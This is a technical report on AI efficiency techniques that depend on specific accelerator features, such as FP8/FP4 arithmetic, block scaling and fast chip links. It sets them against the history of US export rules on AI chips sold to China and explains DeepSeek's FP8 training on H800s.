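# AI efficiency techniques that depend on particular chips, and what export controls do to them

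## AI chips, their generations and the US export rules

AI developers have many ways to make a model cheaper to train or run. Some change only the model or its data and work on any computer. Others depend on features of a particular chip, such as circuits that compute with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, links fast enough to spread one model over many chips, or instructions that the previous chip design lacked. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted which AI chips companies may sell to China, which limits access there to the techniques that need those chips as well as to the chips' raw speed.

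The chips in this report are accelerators, built for the matrix arithmetic that makes up nearly all of an AI model's work. Most descend from graphics processors and are still called GPUs. The American company Nvidia dominates the market, AMD is its main American rival, and Huawei's Ascend processors are the best-known Chinese alternative. Nvidia's chips come in generations, and the chips in each generation share a design. The three generations that matter here are Ampere (the A100), Hopper (the H100 and H200, and the H800 and H20, which Nvidia cut down to meet export rules) and Blackwell (the B200 and B300).

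### What sets a chip's speed

A chip's arithmetic rate is the number of additions and multiplications it can do per second, usually given in trillions (TFLOPS). On an Nvidia chip, most of it comes from the tensor cores, units that multiply blocks of numbers at once. The first tensor cores, introduced in 2017, multiplied two 4-by-4 matrices of 16-bit numbers at 64 multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). Later ones took larger blocks and more number formats. Numbers with fewer bits need less circuitry, so halving the bits generally doubles the operations a chip can do per second, but only if the chip has native support for the format, meaning circuits that compute in it directly. Hopper added native support for 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8), and Blackwell added it for 4-bit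 ones (FP4). Older chips can store numbers in these formats but must convert them before multiplying.

A chip's memory limits the size of the model it can hold. A model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers it has learned, takes up 140 gigabytes when each parameter is stored in 16 bits. That is too large for an H100, which has 80 gigabytes, and nearly fills an H200, which has 141. At 8 bits per parameter, the same model takes up 70 gigabytes and fits on either chip.

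Memory bandwidth is the speed at which data moves from a chip's memory to its arithmetic units. It matters most when a model writes text, because the model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read every parameter the model uses. Reading 70 gigabytes of parameters at the H100's 3.35 terabytes per second takes 21 milliseconds, so a single user gets at most about 48 tokens per second, however fast the arithmetic is. When a chip serves many users together, each read can be used for all of them. Training processes so many tokens at once that arithmetic is more often the limit.

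Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's data-center chips doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took 3.29 to 3.41 years to double. At those rates, arithmetic speed grows about elevenfold in five years and memory size and bandwidth grow less than threefold, which is one reason developers care so much about storing numbers in fewer bits.

The last quantity is link bandwidth, the speed at which chips exchange data. Large models run on many chips, which must constantly swap intermediate results. Within a server or rack, chips use fast scale-up links, such as Nvidia's NVLink. Beyond it, they use a slower scale-out network, such as InfiniBand. An H100 can transfer 450 gigabytes per second in each direction over NVLink, about nine times the 50 it gets over a common InfiniBand connection.

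### Some terms for the work itself

Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Post-training is the shorter stage that turns the pre-trained model into a usable assistant or agent. Much of post-training now consists of having the model write answers, grading them and training on the grades. It therefore combines training, which is limited by a chip's arithmetic speed, with text generation, which is limited by its memory bandwidth.

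Many current models are mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. Each layer has many smaller blocks, called experts, instead of one large block that processes every token, and a small router picks a few experts for each token. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them per token. This design greatly reduces the arithmetic, but all the experts still have to be in memory, usually on different chips, and each token's data has to go to the chips that hold its experts and back in every such layer.

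Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) measures how much of a chip's peak arithmetic goes into the model's own computation. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, with two to compute the prediction and four to compute the corrections. A model with 10 billion active parameters and a trillion training tokens needs about 6 × 10²² operations. A thousand H100s at their 16-bit peak would finish in 17 hours. If the run takes 42 hours, MFU is 40 percent, and the remaining capacity was lost while chips waited for memory, links or other chips. Meta reported 38 to 43 percent for the largest Llama 3 model on H100s. An MFU figure means little without the peak it was measured against, because the same run's MFU is half as high against the FP8 peak as against the 16-bit one.

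### The chips side by side

The table gives peak rates in trillions of operations per second for ordinary ("dense") matrices. Nvidia often advertises figures twice as high, which apply only when two of every four numbers are zero. Link bandwidth is the total for the scale-up links in both directions. The figures come from the makers' published specifications, except those for the H20, which come from material for Nvidia's customers that the trade press printed in late 2023. The figures for the two Ascend chips come from the roadmap Huawei presented in September 2025. The last column is the score that US export rules use.

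| Chip | Year | 16-bit | FP8 | FP4 | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Link bandwidth (GB/s) | Export score (TPP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | none | none | 80 | 2.0 | 600 | 4,992 |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 | 1,979 | none | 80 | 3.35 | 900 | 15,832 |
| H800 | 2023 | 989 | 1,979 | none | 80 | 3.35 | 400 | 15,832 |
| H20 | 2024 | 148 | 296 | none | 96 | 4.0 | 900 | 2,368 |
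| H200 | 2024 | 989 | 1,979 | none | 141 | 4.8 | 900 | 15,832 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 | up to 192 | 8.0 | 1,800 | 36,000 |
| B300 | 2025 | 2,250 | 4,500 | about 14,000 | 288 | 8.0 | 1,800 | about 56,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | 800 | none | none | 128 | 3.2 | 784 | 12,800 |
| Ascend 950 | 2026 | not given | 1,000 | 2,000 | 128 or 144 | 1.6 or 4.0 | 2,000 | 8,000 |

The Ascend 950 is listed with two memory values because Huawei planned two versions, one with cheaper and one with faster memory. The A100 and the Ascend 910C can multiply 8-bit integers quickly, but they lack FP8, which covers a much wider range of values in the same 8 bits.

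### How the export score treats narrow number formats

The score is called total processing performance, or TPP. It is the chip's peak rate in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers:

TPP = operations per second (trillions) × bits per number

The US export rules calculate a chip's "total processing performance" by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the operation. At 16 bits, the H100 scores 989.5 × 16 = 15,832, and the H20 scores 148 × 16 = 2,368, about 15 percent of the H100's score. Only speeds for dense matrices count, and if a chip scores differently in different formats, the highest score applies.

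A chip's score is usually the same in each format. At 8 bits the H100 does 1,979 trillion operations per second, and 1,979 × 8 is again 15,832. A chip that does R operations per second on numbers of b bits and 2R on numbers of b/2 bits has the same score both ways, since 2R × b/2 = R × b. So the rule doesn't give a chip extra weight just for supporting a narrower format. For example, two chips that do 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second both score 4,800, even if only one of them can also do 600 trillion in FP8. A developer who has learned to train in FP8 will get up to twice as much work out of that one.

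There is a case for scoring chips this way, because an 8-bit multiplication does less than a 16-bit one, and counting the two as equal makes progress look faster than it is. Del Sozzo and colleagues object for this reason to "Huang's law", a popular account of Nvidia's progress that compares 16-bit rates on old chips with 4-bit rates on new ones and gives nearly double their own estimate. But discounting narrow formats is right only for developers who cannot use them. From the A100 to the H100, the score rises 3.2 times, but the peak rate rises 6.3 times for a developer who moves from 16-bit training to FP8. From the H200 to the B200, the score rises 2.3 times, but the peak rate rises 4.5 times for a developer who can go from FP8 to FP4.

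The B300 is an exception because Nvidia raised its FP4 rate to about three times its FP8 rate, so its score is about 56,000 at 4 bits and 36,000 at 8 or 16. The gap between permitted and forbidden chips therefore looks wider when measured at 4 bits. Del Sozzo and colleagues put that gap at 23.6 times under the earlier rules and 3.54 times under the newest policy, which match the B300's 4-bit score divided by the H20's score and by the H200's. At 16 bits, the B300 is only 2.3 times as fast as the H200.

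### What each rule withheld

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued the first rule on October 7, 2022. It covered chips that had both a score of at least 4,800, calculated by essentially the same multiplication, and a total link bandwidth of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The A100 exceeded the first threshold slightly and met the second exactly. Because the rule covered only chips that met both thresholds, Nvidia could avoid it by reducing link bandwidth alone. It slowed the links to 400 gigabytes per second, left the 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic unchanged, and sold the resulting chips in China as the A800 and H800. The H800 gave Chinese developers the H100's full FP8 speed with less than half its link bandwidth, and DeepSeek designed its MoE models around the slower links.

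In October 2023 BIS dropped the test on links and set limits on computing power alone. Any chip that scored 4,800 or more was now controlled, which ended sales of the H800. BIS also added a second measure, performance density, which is the score divided by the area of the chip. This stopped makers from getting around the limit by selling many small, efficient chips. A lower tier began at a score of 2,400 for chips of moderate density. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scores 2,368, just below that tier. Its density is low because it is a full-sized Hopper chip with most of its computing power disabled.

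The new rules did not limit memory, and they no longer limited the links between chips. Nvidia gave the H20 the full 900 gigabytes per second of NVLink and more memory bandwidth than the H100. The H20 is a poor chip for pre-training because it has only 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed. But it can be better than the H100 for generating text, because reading 70 gigabytes from memory takes 17.5 milliseconds on an H20 and 21 on an H100.

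In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 also needed a license. This time the requirement was based on memory bandwidth and link bandwidth, which TPP leaves out. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on unsold chips and orders. In July the government said it would grant the licenses after all, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15 percent of the revenue from licensed sales. By then Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, and they later urged companies not to buy it.

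The next change went much further. On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X could go to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee, as a legal note on JD Supra recounts. The formal policy followed on January 15, 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Until then BIS had presumed that it would deny such applications. It now reviews them case by case if the chip has

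- a TPP below 21,000, and
- a total DRAM bandwidth, meaning the speed of the connection to the chip's main memory, below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

The H200 is well below both limits, at 15,832 and 4,800. The MI325X is only slightly below them, at 20,800 and 6,000 according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*. The B200 exceeds both.

The easier review comes with several conditions. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American order and that production for China will not take factory capacity from chips for American users. The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment. The easier review also covers only exports from the United States, so chips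 that TSMC makes for Nvidia in Taiwan must pass through the United States first, where they face a 25 percent tariff.

The rule sets no limit on number formats. A Blackwell chip cut down to a score of 20,000, with slower memory, would meet both thresholds and could still do 5,000 trillion FP4 operations per second, two and a half times the H200's FP8 rate. For now, such a chip would not qualify, because the rule also requires a chip to have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. That requirement and the B200's overall speed keep FP4 hardware out of China.

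### Licenses, deliveries and Beijing's limits

On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a legal power to publish license records that are normally secret. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). BIS approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter, from December 2025 through May 2026, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

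EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that Nvidia received permission to sell 75,000 chips each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and AMD to sell 75,000 each to one ByteDance subsidiary and one Tencent subsidiary. It also reports that the tables, dated May 11, list the transactions as "Approved, not shipped".

On July 14 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the quantity of these chips delivered to mainland China and Hong Kong was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Blackwell chips remained barred. Deliveries then rose for a while. On a November 17 call, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter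 that ended on October 25, but that it was no longer shipping them and had included none in its forecast (AsiaOne, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*). Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

Beijing's own policy probably explains part of this. In July, Chinese officials told companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s if they stated how many they wanted and why. The total might stay below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). In August, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent under import licenses that China granted one by one, and that most of each company's American allowance had to stay outside the mainland.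 The Chinese government wanted companies to use the H200 for training and to prefer Chinese chips for running models.

By early November several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and about 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval. Both numbers come from unnamed people whom Reuters quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The larger number is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion in Nvidia's accounts, which would be only $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of an H200's price. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of those chips as sales, or the 600,000 figure is too high. Demand was not the obstacle, since a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on mainland China's unofficial market by the end of October, about three times its price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba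 and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a weaker graphics card that the export rules allow.

Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. Under the newest US rule, in force since November 19, 2026, an exporter needs a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12,000,000, or about 758 H200s, 333 B200s or 214 B300s, whether in one data center or across several that operate as a unit. Data centers already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a license. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk that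 buyers will pass them on, but it exempts qualifying American companies there.

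## How an efficiency gain can depend on a chip

A developer who has to use an older or cut-down chip keeps some efficiency gains and loses others. To sort them, it helps to measure each gain as a ratio, g: the cost of a job in chip-hours without the technique, divided by its cost with the technique, for a model of the same quality. Suppose g is 1.5 on the chip the technique was designed for. On another chip, there are four possibilities:

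- The chip lacks a circuit that the technique needs. Then g falls to 1, or below 1 if the chip has to spend time converting numbers.
- The chip can deliver only part of the benefit, such as the saving in memory but not the faster arithmetic. Then g is somewhere between 1 and 1.5.
- The technique would work, but the existing code doesn't suit the chip. Then g is 1 until someone rewrites the code, after which it returns to roughly 1.5.
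- The technique is a change to the model's mathematics and uses only ordinary operations. Then g is about 1.5 on any chip.

An efficiency gain can depend on a circuit that some chips lack. An H100, for example, has no native support for FP4, so using the format does not make the multiplication itself faster.

FP4 can still save memory and communication on an H100. In *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) kept all the large multiplications in FP8 but used FP4 to store intermediate results and to send tokens to their experts. Each value they sent took up 0.53 bytes instead of 1.03, including its share of the scale factors. On a model with 671 billion parameters, this cut peak memory for intermediate results by 14.8 percent and raised training speed by 12.5 percent, from 1,157 to 1,302 tokens per second per chip. They went back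 to FP8 for the pass that computes the corrections, because the conversions there took more time than the smaller messages saved. FP4 therefore falls under two of the four cases, which classify individual gains rather than whole techniques.

Megatron Core, Nvidia's library for training large models, contains code that needs rewriting for other chips. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer involves many small multiplications, at least one per expert, and doing them together in one kernel is faster than doing them separately. Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes one such kernel, which at the time supported only 16-bit numbers on Hopper. Each additional format or chip required separate development and tuning.

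Rotary position embeddings are a purely mathematical gain. In a language model's attention step, each token has a query vector, which the model compares with the key vectors of other tokens. Rotary embeddings tell the model where the tokens are by rotating each vector through angles proportional to its position. If R with a subscript stands for the rotation at that position, a query q at position m and a key k at position n give the score

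(Rₘq) · (Rₙk) = q · Rₙ₋ₘk

which depends on the positions only through the distance between them. Any accelerator can do these few multiplications and additions.

### Gains that depend on the amount of computing

Some techniques help only in large training runs, whichever chips are used. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) call an advance compute-independent if it helps about equally at low and high amounts of computing. They call it compute-dependent if it helps a lot at high amounts but helps little or even hurts at low ones. They measure the benefit as compute-equivalent gain, which is the computing the old method needs to reach a given performance divided by the computing the new method needs. They estimate computing as active parameters times training steps.

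To test the idea, they trained small versions of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Each run lasted 50,000 steps. They calculated the gain as 50,000 divided by the number of steps a modified model needed to match the unmodified model's final loss (prediction error). If a modified model never reached that loss, they compared the two at the modified model's lowest loss.

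| Change to the model | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The last three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Layer normalization keeps the numbers inside the model in a steady range. In multi-query attention, parts of the attention step share keys and values, and in sparse attention, each token looks at only some of the earlier ones. Sanderson and colleagues had classified multi-query and sparse attention as compute-dependent, and the results seem to fit, since both harmed the small model but barely harmed the larger one.

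Three compute-independent advances gave a gain of up to 3.5 times in the smaller model but only 1.8 times in the larger one, although such advances are supposed to help equally at every scale. FlashAttention contributed almost nothing to either gain. It computes the same attention result faster, so its true gain on this measure is 1, and the measured 1.06 gives some idea of the noise. It did cut training time, from 106 minutes to 83 for the small model and from 484 to 320 for the larger one.

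Two of the numbers also don't fit the formula. In the larger model, multi-query and sparse attention reached losses of 3.535 and 3.418, both below the unmodified model's lowest loss of 3.542. Each must therefore have matched the unmodified model within 50,000 steps, so its gain should be at least 1. Correcting this would probably strengthen the case that these two methods improve with scale. But the two model sizes differ by a factor of only about two, the runs stopped long before the models had finished learning, and the experiments left out MoE, post-training and better data.

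For the larger advances, Sanderson and colleagues relied on published results. They estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, improved efficiency 20 to 50 times and MoE 7 to 11 times, compared with about 1.7 times each for rotary embeddings and layer normalization. The estimate of 11 comes from comparing the chip-hours that DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed, but those models differ in much more than MoE. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that limits on hardware can slow progress but can't stop it, because the largest gains are compute-dependent and the smaller ones are available to everyone.

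Later work supports the idea that big gains need scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that the scale-independent changes they tested added up to less than a tenfold gain. They attribute 88 percent of the progress they could account for up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes whose benefit grows with the amount of computing. One was the move from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, to transformers. The other was the Chinchilla rule for dividing a computing budget between a larger model and more training data. These estimates are long extrapolations from transformers with at most 29 million parameters.

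### Why the two classifications cut across each other

Sanderson and colleagues count FlashAttention as compute-independent because it speeds up both small and large models. But they concede that it is "highly dependent on hardware architecture". It gets its speed by fitting the work to the fast memory inside a GPU, and its developers wrote the third version for Nvidia's Hopper chips and the fourth for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Anyone using other chips needs different code to get the same benefit, even for a small model.

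The Chinchilla rule for dividing computing between model size and training data is arithmetic, so it works on any chip, but it matters mainly to developers with a lot of computing to divide. Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models depend on both the type of chip and the amount of computing. Sanderson and colleagues classify MoE as compute-dependent partly because large MoE models need so much memory and such fast links between chips.

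Export controls can limit how many chips a country gets or which kinds, so it matters whether an efficiency gain depends on the number of chips or on their type. A Chinese company with a very large number of A100s could benefit from the Chinchilla rule, but its chips don't have FP8 arithmetic. A small laboratory with one B200 would have FP4 arithmetic but none of the gains that appear only in large runs.

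### Using a technique and inventing it

A developer may be able to use a technique on hardware that would have been too small to invent it on. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the total operations and hardware capacity used to develop 36 pre-training innovations that Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 used. Barnett added up the operations for every model trained in each innovation's original paper, and measured hardware capacity as the combined peak speed of the researchers' chips, where the paper reported them. The original transformer, for example, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on one machine with eight chips, whose combined peak speed was 85 trillion operations per second, less than a tenth of one H100's.

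An innovation can take few operations to develop but still need fast hardware. ZeRO, a method for dividing a model's training data structures among many chips, took a negligible number of operations to develop because its inventors didn't need to train a model to the end. But to show that it worked, they needed hardware capable of about 50,000 trillion operations per second, or roughly 50 H100s. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations.

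Barnett then found that about half of the innovations would have been possible with no more total operations than it took to train GPT-2, and that about half would have been possible with no more hardware than eight H100s. Barnett infers from this that export controls are unlikely to slow the invention of better algorithms in rival countries.

That inference is weaker for the techniques that depend on chips. Barnett's list gives a hardware capacity for 23 of the innovations, and nine of them clearly exceed the cap of eight H100s. Eight of the nine are methods for spreading training over many chips, and the ninth is an early system for training in FP8. The transformer, rotary embeddings and even the first FlashAttention fit easily under the cap. The cap would therefore have allowed the mathematical ideas but blocked much of the work on using large clusters. The cap also counts only speed.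 A laboratory without FP8 circuits can't measure the benefit of FP8 arithmetic, however many chips it has.

The estimates have other limits, which mostly make invention seem to need less hardware than it did. They leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale. On the other hand, researchers with less hardware would probably have used it more carefully. The capacity behind a typical innovation also grew by a factor of 2.14 a year, and on that trend the median would reach about 1,000 H100s in 2028.

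Researchers can develop part of a technique without the chip it needs by simulating that chip's arithmetic. *FP4 All the Way* (2025) presents an FP4 training method developed on Gaudi2, an Intel accelerator with no FP4 circuits. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026) took the same approach on AMD's MI300X, and *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026) did so for formats that future Huawei chips may support. The software rounds each number to a value that FP4 can represent, then calculates in a wider format. This reproduces the rounding errors, which shows whether a model still learns. It doesn't measure how fast training would run on a chip with FP4 circuits, and the extra conversions made the Gaudi2 runs slower than ordinary training.

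Simulation can also miss faults in the chip itself. *Pretraining large language models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware* (2026), whose experiments ran on an AMD chip with FP4 circuits, warns that simulation can obscure whether training is stable. For example, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hopper's tensor cores drop some of the digits when they add up FP8 products, which can destabilize the training of large models. A simulation based only on the definition of FP8 would not have revealed this. DeepSeek could find it because the H800 has the H100's full FP8 circuits. The company tested its FP8 method on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters before the final run.

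### A workaround that helps on unrestricted chips

DeepSeek's way of coping with the H800's slow links is hard to classify under the four-way distinction. Its training schedule, DualPipe, has chips exchange the tokens of one batch while they compute on another. The company also published DeepEP, its code for sending tokens to experts and back. Because an export rule prompted this work, one might expect it to be useful only on restricted chips.

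DeepSeek's workaround for the H800's reduced NVLink bandwidth is also very useful on the H100, which has the full bandwidth. When Nvidia trained a model of DeepSeek-V3's design on H100s, it spread the experts over 64 chips in eight servers. With the standard method of exchanging tokens, communication between servers would have taken nearly half of each training step. DeepEP reduced that share to 30 to 40 percent, and a schedule much like DualPipe cut the time chips spent waiting to under 5 percent. The workaround helped on the H100 too because the worst bottleneck was the InfiniBand network between servers, which is no faster for an H100 than for an H800.

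The overlapping schedule matters much less on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack that connects 72 Blackwell chips by NVLink. All 64 chips fit inside one rack, communication is already fast enough, and Nvidia left the schedule out of its best configuration. So g for this schedule is about 1 on the GB200, as it would be if the chip lacked a necessary circuit. But the developer has lost nothing, because there is little waiting left to remove. The definition therefore needs another condition, that a lower g is a loss only if the other chip still has the overhead the technique would have removed.

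DeepEP is closer to the case where code needs rewriting. Nvidia built its own version of the idea, called HybridEP, which also suits the larger rack. In *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, sending tokens to experts on 64 H100s took 9.2 milliseconds with the standard method and 4.6 with HybridEP. On 64 GB200s it took 0.93 and 0.68, so the speedup fell from 2 times to 1.4. Other developers can use DeepSeek's code directly, but with limits. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) recommends the second version of DeepEP for traffic between servers and a different method within them. Sending all of that traffic in Blackwell's own 8-bit format would require new DeepEP kernels.

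## Training in 8-bit and 4-bit number formats

The gains that depend most directly on a chip's circuits come from narrow number formats. A floating-point number has a sign bit, some exponent bits and some mantissa bits:

value = ± (1 + mantissa) × 2^exponent

The mantissa is a fraction between 0 and 1. For example, 6 is 1.5 × 2², with a mantissa of 0.5 and an exponent of 2. More exponent bits widen a format's range, and more mantissa bits put more values between consecutive powers of two. BF16 has eight exponent bits and seven mantissa bits, which gives it 128 steps between 1 and 2. The most common FP8 format, E4M3, has four exponent bits and three mantissa bits, so it has only eight steps between 1 and 2, and its largest value is 448. Another FP8 format, E5M2, has one more exponent bit and one fewer mantissa bit, which gives it a wider range but fewer steps. FP4 usually means E2M1, which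 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives.

A circuit multiplies two such numbers by adding their exponents and multiplying their mantissas. The mantissa multiplier takes up most of the space, and its size grows roughly with the square of the number of mantissa digits. BF16 has eight of these digits, counting the leading 1, while E4M3 has four and E2M1 has two, so the multiplier needs 64, 16 or 4 one-bit products. The circuits that add up the results and deliver the inputs shrink much less, so halving the number of bits usually only doubles a chip's speed. Narrow numbers also take up less memory and move faster between memory and the arithmetic units.

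### Block scaling

The main problem with narrow formats is their limited range. E4M3 covers about 18 doublings from its smallest positive value to its largest, and E2M1 covers fewer than four. Developers therefore divide a group of numbers by a scale factor before rounding, and multiply the result by the same factor afterwards. They usually choose the factor so that the largest number in the group becomes the format's largest value, which is 6 in E2M1.

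This works badly if one number is much larger than the rest. The table shows eight numbers, one of them 24, after rounding to FP4 in three ways. With a single scale of 24 / 6 = 4, 0.75 becomes 0.19, which rounds to 0. With a separate scale for each block of four, the first block gets a scale of 1.2 / 6 = 0.2, and 0.75 becomes 3.75, which rounds to 4. Multiplying 4 by the scale gives 0.8.

| | Block 1 | | | | Block 2 | | | |
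|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.32 | −0.45 | 0.75 | 1.2 | 0.4 | −0.9 | 0.6 | 24 |
| One scale for all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| One scale per block | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| One power-of-two scale per block | 0.375 | −0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

With block scaling, an outlier damages only the numbers in its own block, so smaller blocks lose fewer numbers. In the last row, scales must be powers of two. The first block's scale therefore rises from 0.2 to 0.25, its largest number becomes 4.8, and the value 6 goes unused. Power-of-two scales are simple to apply because the chip only has to add exponents, but they can waste up to one doubling of range. FP8 has enough range to absorb that loss, but it is a large part of FP4's range.

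The Open Compute Project, an industry group, standardized the "microscaling" formats MXFP8 and MXFP4. Nvidia designed its own 4-bit format, NVFP4, with smaller blocks and more precise scales. Because those scales have a limited range, NVFP4 adds one more scale for the whole matrix.

| Format | Each number | Numbers per scale | Type of scale | Bits per number, with scale | Peak speed against BF16 |
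|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3's FP8 | E4M3 | 128, or 128 × 128 | FP32 | 8.25, or just over 8 | 2× on Hopper |
| MXFP8 | E4M3 or E5M2 | 32 | power of two | 8.25 | 2× on Blackwell |
| MXFP4 | E2M1 | 32 | power of two | 4.25 | 4× on B200, 6× on B300 |
| NVFP4 | E2M1 | 16 | E4M3, plus one FP32 per matrix | 4.5 | 4× on B200, 6× on B300 |

Block scaling depends on the chip because of where the scales enter a matrix multiplication. Each number in the result is a sum of K products. If each matrix has one scale, s for one and t for the other, both can wait until the end:

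result = s × t × (sum of all K products)

With blocks, each block j has its own scales, and they belong inside the sum:

result = s₁t₁ × (sum over block 1) + s₂t₂ × (sum over block 2) + ...

The chip has to apply the scales at the end of every block, and Hopper's tensor cores cannot do that themselves.

### DeepSeek-V3's FP8 training on the H800

DeepSeek solved this problem in software. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a training run on 2,048 H800s. Most of a model's arithmetic is in its linear layers, which multiply incoming data by a matrix of weights. DeepSeek used FP8 for all three matrix multiplications that training requires in each of these layers: one to make the prediction, one to pass the error back to earlier layers, and one to work out how to change the weights.

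DeepSeek used one scale for each group of 128 neighboring values in a single token's activations, the model's intermediate results. This group is called a 1 × 128 tile. Weights got one scale for each 128 × 128 block. DeepSeek computed every scale from the current values, whereas some earlier FP8 systems estimated scales from previous steps. The small groups also let DeepSeek use E4M3 everywhere, while others had used E5M2 for the backward pass because of its wider range.

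Tiles complicate the backward pass, because the chip has to turn the matrix on its side and regroup the numbers into 128 × 1 tiles. Square blocks would avoid this, so DeepSeek tried them for the multiplication that passes errors back. In a run of about 300 billion tokens, a model with 16 billion parameters diverged, meaning its loss rose instead of falling. DeepSeek suspects that a few tokens produce much larger errors than the others, which makes the shared scale too coarse for the rest of their block.

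Several parts stayed in BF16 or FP32 (ordinary 32-bit numbers):

- the embedding, which turns tokens into vectors, and the output head, which turns vectors back into token probabilities;
- the router that picks experts;
- normalization and attention;
- the master copy of the weights, to which the optimizer adds its many tiny changes, and the accumulated gradients.

These parts take little of the total arithmetic, so keeping them precise costs little speed.

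#### The missing digits

DeepSeek also had to deal with the digits that Hopper's tensor cores drop when they add up FP8 products. The cores keep only about 14 bits of each product. A running total between 4,096 and 8,192 can change only in steps of 0.5, so adding 0.4 to it changes nothing. In DeepSeek's test with random matrices and K = 4,096 products per sum, the largest relative error was nearly 2 percent. The error tends to grow with K, which is large in large models.

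Other researchers have since confirmed the limit. *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* (2026) cites measurements showing that these sums keep 13 binary digits after the leading one, and notes that Nvidia itself documents their precision as between 16-bit and 32-bit. Only the FP8 circuits have this weakness. *Hawkeye* (2026) found that Hopper keeps 25 bits for 16-bit inputs.

DeepSeek fixed this by ending each tensor core sum after 128 elements. The chip then copies the partial sum to the CUDA cores, its ordinary arithmetic units, which multiply it by the block scales and add it to a full 32-bit total, so the same step solves both problems. At K = 4,096, the tensor core computes 32 short sums, which accumulate little error, instead of one long sum. To hide the delay, DeepSeek had two groups of threads take turns, with one using the tensor core while the other moved its partial sums.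 It found that 128 was the shortest interval that clearly improved accuracy without much overhead.

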